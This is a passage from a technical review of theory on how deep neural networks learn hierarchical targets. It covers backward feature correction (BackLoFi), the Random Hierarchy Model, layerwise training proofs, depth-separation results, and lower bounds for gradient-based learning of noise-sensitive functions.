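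$$\mathbb{E}[y\,Z\,S]=\mathbb{E}[QZ]\,\mathbb{E}[S]+\mathbb{E}[Z^2]\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]=1.$$

In the full target, $Z$ has a symmetry that prevents any transformation of the label from revealing the hidden features either. The target therefore resembles the "generative staircases" that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their two-layer result, except that the signal has to travel back down from a higher layer. Dandi and colleagues call it a deep staircase.

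To analyse the effect, they replace gradient descent with a simpler algorithm. Its forward version builds the network from the bottom up. At each layer it picks directions that stand out in averages of the inputs weighted by the label, and then passes them through random nonlinear units. The version with backward coupling, BackLoFi, then goes back down through the layers. At each one it computes the matrix

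$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\,z(x)^\top\big],$$

where $g$ now lists the derivatives for the units of the layer above and $z$ is the input to the layer being corrected. The matrix's leading singular vectors pair a lower feature with a response in the upper layer, chosen so that the product of the two correlates with the label. BackLoFi adds these features to the lower layer.

If each group of lower features, visible or hidden, has about $\sqrt d$ members, Dandi and colleagues estimate that it takes about $d^{2.5}$ examples to find the visible features and about $d^3$ to find the hidden ones. For $d=100$, that is 100,000 and a million examples. The second figure holds only if the backward signal is as strong as their calculation suggests. In simulations, joint gradient descent and BackLoFi learned from the hidden part of the target, but their layerwise counterparts did not.

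This is a clearer separation than the 2020 paper gives, because the forward method misses the hidden features no matter how many examples it has. But it applies to one layerwise method, which uses only certain averages, and doesn't show that others would fail. The link to real training is also partial, because the theorem about gradient descent covers only early training with the surrounding layers fixed. Under those conditions, it shows that the same pairs of features grow when two adjacent layers start with very small weights.

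Dandi and colleagues also tested BackLoFi on CIFAR-10 photographs, divided into animals and vehicles. It beat the forward method at every training-set size, for both fully connected and convolutional networks of equal width. The advantage was greatest with little data. A convolutional network trained by BackLoFi on 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of one trained by the forward method on 50,000.

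BackLoFi did as well as ordinary gradient descent on the fully connected network with up to 5,000 training images, and two points better on the convolutional network with 500. Gradient descent did better on the largest training sets, where BackLoFi closed about half of the gap between the forward method and gradient descent. The settings for both methods were chosen for their results on the test images, so the absolute error rates are probably a little too low. BackLoFi's gain over the forward method is still fairly direct evidence that signals from higher layers improve lower features on real images, because the backward pass is the main difference between the two algorithms.

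## Can deep networks provably learn one layer at a time?

Backward correction matters when a lower layer can't learn accurate features without the layers above it. For other targets, each layer can learn its features in its own stage of training, and later layers can use those features without changing them. This makes proofs much simpler, because each stage involves only one layer. In 2026, theorists used this approach for networks whose depth grows with the size of the input.

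### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced an artificial classification task called the Random Hierarchy Model. The model generates each input from its label by replacing the label with $s$ symbols, then replacing each of those with $s$ new symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. The $d=s^L$ symbols at the last level are the input. Every symbol has $m$ rules, each giving a different replacement string, and the model picks one at random each time. The rules are drawn at random once, before any data is generated. No string can come from two different symbols, so the input determines the label.

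The model is structured like images, where a scene contains objects, objects have parts, and each part can look several ways. Here is a small set of rules with two labels, A and B, and $s=m=L=2$.

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| A | pq or qr |
| B | rp or qp |
| p | 12 or 31 |
| q | 23 or 11 |
| r | 33 or 21 |

To generate an input for label A, the model might start with pq, then replace p with 12 and q with 11. The learner sees the input 1211 and the label A, but never the intermediate string pq.

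The pairs 12 and 31 are synonyms because both stand for p. A learner can discover this by counting labels. The label is A for every input that starts with 12 or 31, half of those that start with 23 or 11, and none of those that start with 33 or 21. Once the learner has grouped the synonyms, it can replace each pair with one symbol, which halves the length of the input. It can then do the same at the next level.

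In experiments, deep networks needed about $n_c\,m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of labels. Two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs. With $s=2$ and $n_c=m$, there are $m^{s^L}$ possible inputs, which gives the following numbers for $m=10$.

| Levels $L$ | Input length | Deep network, $n_c\,m^L$ | Two-layer network, $m^{s^L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
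| 3 | 8 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 4 | 16 | 100,000 | $10^{16}$ |

The evidence for the last column is limited, since Cagnetta and colleagues measured two-layer networks only for $L=2$. The formula for deep networks has more support, including a calculation that explains it. With $L=3$, 10 labels, 10 rules per symbol and 10 symbols at each level, a label can produce the first pair of input symbols through $10^3$ sequences of choices. These are spread over 100 possible pairs, so each label can produce each pair in about 10 ways. Because the rules are random, this number varies by about $\sqrt{10}$, or roughly a third. To detect differences of that size, a learner has to see each combination of label and pair about 10 times. The 1,000 combinations therefore require about 10,000 examples, which is $n_c\,m^L$.

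Depth alone doesn't ensure that a network learns a hierarchical task efficiently. Deep networks in the lazy regime needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the task. Cagnetta and colleagues also tested rules that make every label equally likely for every pair, so counting how often each pair occurs with each label gives no information. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

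### A proof for the deep network

Two earlier papers studied similar data. In 2016, Elchanan Mossel proved that a class of deep algorithms can recover such labels efficiently and a class of shallow ones can't, but he left open how this result relates to training networks by gradient descent. In 2018, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave a provably correct method that inserts clustering steps between steps of gradient descent.

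In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network can learn the task from about $m^L$ examples without separate clustering steps. The network has one layer per level. Each layer splits its input into patches of $s$ symbols, passes every patch through the same random sines and cosines, and multiplies the result by a trained matrix.

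Training starts with the layer nearest the input. Gradient descent adjusts the layer's matrix to predict the label from the first patch alone, which is a convex problem, and the matrix is then frozen. The best prediction is the probability of each label given that patch. In the example, the layer learns to output approximately $(1,0)$ for 12 and 31, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for 23 and 11, and $(0,1)$ for 33 and 21. These three vectors take the place of p, q and r, and the next layer trains on them in the same way.

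Using only the first patch loses nothing here, since the same rules apply at every position. The second pair in the example would be less useful because q and r appear there only under label A, so they look alike.

With finitely many examples, the learned vectors for two synonyms differ slightly, and such errors could grow from layer to layer. The random features prevent this by mapping very close vectors to almost the same features and clearly separated vectors to features nearly at right angles. As a result, the accuracy required of one layer depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required of the next.

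The layer nearest the input needs about $m^L$ examples, the next about $m^{L-1}$, and so on. For $m=10$, the lowest layer uses about 90% of the data. It needs the most examples because the label's influence is weakest there.

The proof assumes that the learner is given $s$, that no possible patch is too rare, and that patches with different meanings have clearly different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues verified the last condition for random rules when $m$, $s$ and the number of symbols $V$ are each roughly $\log d$. Their bound on the number of examples contains the factor $V^2m^2sL$, which is 60,000 for $V=m=10$, $s=2$ and $L=3$. The theorem explains how the number of examples needed grows with depth, but the experiments needed far fewer examples than the bound.

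### When layerwise training should work

Ren and colleagues suggest, as an informal principle, that layerwise training succeeds on a hierarchical target under three conditions. They don't claim that the conditions are necessary.

Learning one layer at a time requires the label to correlate with lower-level parts of the target. Otherwise the lowest layer has nothing to learn from while the layers above it are untrained. The random hierarchy with equal label frequencies and the parity of many random bits both fail this condition.

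The signal must also be clean enough that a lower layer trained to fit the label doesn't start fitting higher parts of the target. In the Random Hierarchy Model, once you know that a pair stands for p, knowing whether it is 12 or 31 doesn't help you predict the label. Treating the two differently therefore wouldn't help the lower layer fit the label.

Finally, the lower features must be identifiable, meaning that a layer that fits the signal also learns features the next layer can use. These needn't be the original features. In the example, the probability vectors are enough because they differ for p, q and r.

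Allen-Zhu and Li's sums of squares meet the correlation and identifiability conditions, but the signal isn't clean, so the lower layer picks up errors that layerwise training would freeze. Dandi and colleagues' deep staircases fail the correlation condition because their lower features are hidden.

The learner also affects whether the signal is clean. A layer too weak to approximate the higher terms can't pick up this kind of error, so limiting what each layer can represent can sometimes make layerwise training work.

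### Are shallow networks really worse?

No one has proved that shallow networks need exponentially many examples for the Random Hierarchy Model. But Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a separation for a different target, again with layerwise training. The inputs are random bits equal to $\pm1$. For $d=8$, the target is

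$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12\,(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8)+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big].$$

With $d$ bits there are $\log_2 d$ levels, each contributing equally to the average squared label. The learner doesn't know which bits belong together, but as with the smaller target $u+v+uv$, it can find the correct pairs first and then test only products of features it has already found. For $d=1{,}024$, the search starts with 512 pairs and ends with the product of all 1,024 bits. Different products are orthogonal, so at every level the other products in the target don't change the correlation between a given product and the label.

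A network with about $\log_2 d$ layers can carry out this search in polynomial time. The theorem covers training by coordinate descent on one layer at a time, not ordinary SGD.

The lower bound applies to networks of any fixed depth and polynomial width, however they are trained. If the activation is smooth and the weights are small, a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt d$ can approximate the network. But at least a third of the target's average square comes from terms of degree $\sqrt d$ or more, so the network's squared error is at least $1/16$ once $d$ is large enough.

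The limit on the weights is essential to the theorem. A product of $k$ bits depends only on their sum, so $k$ ReLUs and a constant can compute it. A two-layer network can then compute the whole target with about $d\log_2 d$ ReLUs, or 10,240 for $d=1{,}024$. But some of its hidden weight vectors have length $\sqrt d$, and the theorem covers only networks whose weight matrices stretch vectors by at most a tiny power of $d$. With one hidden layer, that power is below $1/512$, so the limit is a factor of about 1.03 when $d$ is a million. Requiring smooth activations wouldn't be enough to rule out this construction, because smooth activations such as softplus can imitate ReLUs if the weights are large.

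This is still the strongest separation between fixed-depth networks and deeper ones that an algorithm can train. It shows that shallow networks with modest weights can't represent the target. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent could find a shallow solution with larger weights.

### Learning with every intermediate label

Daniely considers much deeper hierarchies, but gives the learner much more information by attaching many labels to each example. For an image, these might include simple labels such as "this pixel is red" and "curved line", and a more complex one such as "leaf". The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and each of the others is an easy function of simpler labels. An easy function here is the sign of a polynomial of constant degree, with a limit on the size of its coefficients.

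The training examples don't specify which labels are simple or how the labels depend on each other, but each example includes the correct value of every label. Daniely proved that a residual network trained one block at a time can learn all the labels in this setting. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the number of labels, the input dimension and the inverse of the error.

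The first block learns the simplest labels by fitting a linear function over random features. The next labels are easy functions of these, but the network's outputs aren't yet exact labels. An output of 0.1 has the right sign for the label $+1$, and yet a polynomial that works on $\pm1$ may fail on 0.1. The following blocks therefore have to sharpen the outputs. They can do so by approximating

$$q(z)=\tfrac32z-\tfrac12z^3,$$

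which pushes numbers between $-1$ and 1 away from zero. Starting from 0.1, repeated application gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. Once the outputs are close to $\pm1$, another block can learn the next level of labels.

The guaranteed improvement per block is much smaller than in this calculation. If every label is the product of two simpler ones and there are a million examples, the theorem requires more than a thousand blocks for each level of the hierarchy.

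Most of the result probably comes from the extra labels. For any polynomial-size circuit, one can construct a hierarchy in which one of the labels is the circuit's output. The circuit could compute a cryptographic function, which no efficient algorithm is likely to learn from the final output alone but which becomes learnable when all the intermediate values are given as labels. Ren and colleagues point out that access to these intermediate values makes the clean-signal condition hold almost automatically.

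So Daniely's theorem shows that a deep network can learn a long computation when the data reveal its steps. It doesn't show that the network can discover those steps itself, as the Random Hierarchy Model requires. The theorem still covers deeper targets than earlier theorems do, since some of its targets need networks of polynomial depth, whereas logarithmic depth is enough for the earlier ones.

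Daniely argues that modern datasets resemble this setting, because people have labelled many things at many levels of detail. The labels needn't match the steps of the computation exactly. In one model, each label is a majority vote over $k$ randomly chosen units of a circuit, and enough of these labels still form a learnable hierarchy. But with $k=3$, 100 units per level and 100 input bits, this requires more than about 60,000 labels per level, leaving out logarithmic factors.

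Real training examples also usually come with only one of the many labels that apply to them. Daniely notes that other efficient algorithms can learn from such data, but it is still an open question whether gradient-based training of networks can. The proof also uses an unusual loss, which is infinite when an output has the wrong sign or has magnitude greater than 1.

### Deep networks need a simple starting point

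Like layerwise training, gradient descent on all the layers of a deep network needs a form of correlation with simple parts. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that if three-layer networks can't do even slightly better than a trivial predictor on a target, gradient descent on a deep network can't learn that target in a polynomial number of steps.

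As with parities, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. At a standard random initialization, each derivative is a fairly smooth function of the input, so a wide enough three-layer network can approximate it. If no such network correlates with the target, none of the derivatives does either. The gradient then contains almost no information about the target, and the loss stays near its initial value.

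One example is a two-valued version of Telgarsky's sawtooth function, which a deep network can represent but can't learn in this way.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, smooth activations and a fixed input dimension, and its three-layer networks may have more than polynomial width. Malach and colleagues also proved that a statistical-query algorithm, whether or not it trains a network, can efficiently do slightly better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if some kernel method of polynomial size can approximate those targets slightly better than guessing.

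A target can have a simple part that gets training started and still need many layers for high accuracy, so neither result means that depth is useless. In the sum of nested products with $d=1{,}024$, the pairs alone account for 10% of the average squared label. A target consisting only of the product of all 1,024 bits would have no such simple part to start from.

Composing functions can itself remove the simple part. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, studied trees in which the inputs are independent, no two branches share an input, and every node applies a function that isn't close to linear. They asked how strongly the output for an input correlates with the output for a slightly noisy copy of it. If $\rho$ is the correlation entering a node and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the node's variance that isn't linear, the correlation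 leaving it is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)\rho+\varepsilon\rho^2,$$

when the functions take two values.

Suppose every node outputs the majority of three bits, and noise flips each input bit with probability 5%. The correlation between a node's values with and without noise is 0.9 at the inputs and 0.86 after one level. After ten levels, with 59,049 inputs, it is 0.17. If every node instead multiplies two bits, each level squares the correlation. After ten levels it is about $10^{-47}$.

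A function this sensitive to noise has little correlation with any low-degree polynomial. Li and Mossel use this to prove that statistical-query algorithms need more than polynomial resources for agnostic learning, where the labels may be arbitrary. When the labels are exact, their lower bound for noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks is weaker. It exceeds every polynomial if each node is completely uncorrelated with linear functions, as a product of bits is, but it is only polynomial for nodes such as majorities, so gradient descent might still learn those targets efficiently.

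These bounds don't contradict the proof for the Random Hierarchy Model. In that model, the label generates the input, so the input symbols depend on one another. Li and Mossel also note that the proof covers a range of parameters analogous to functions that are stable under noise.
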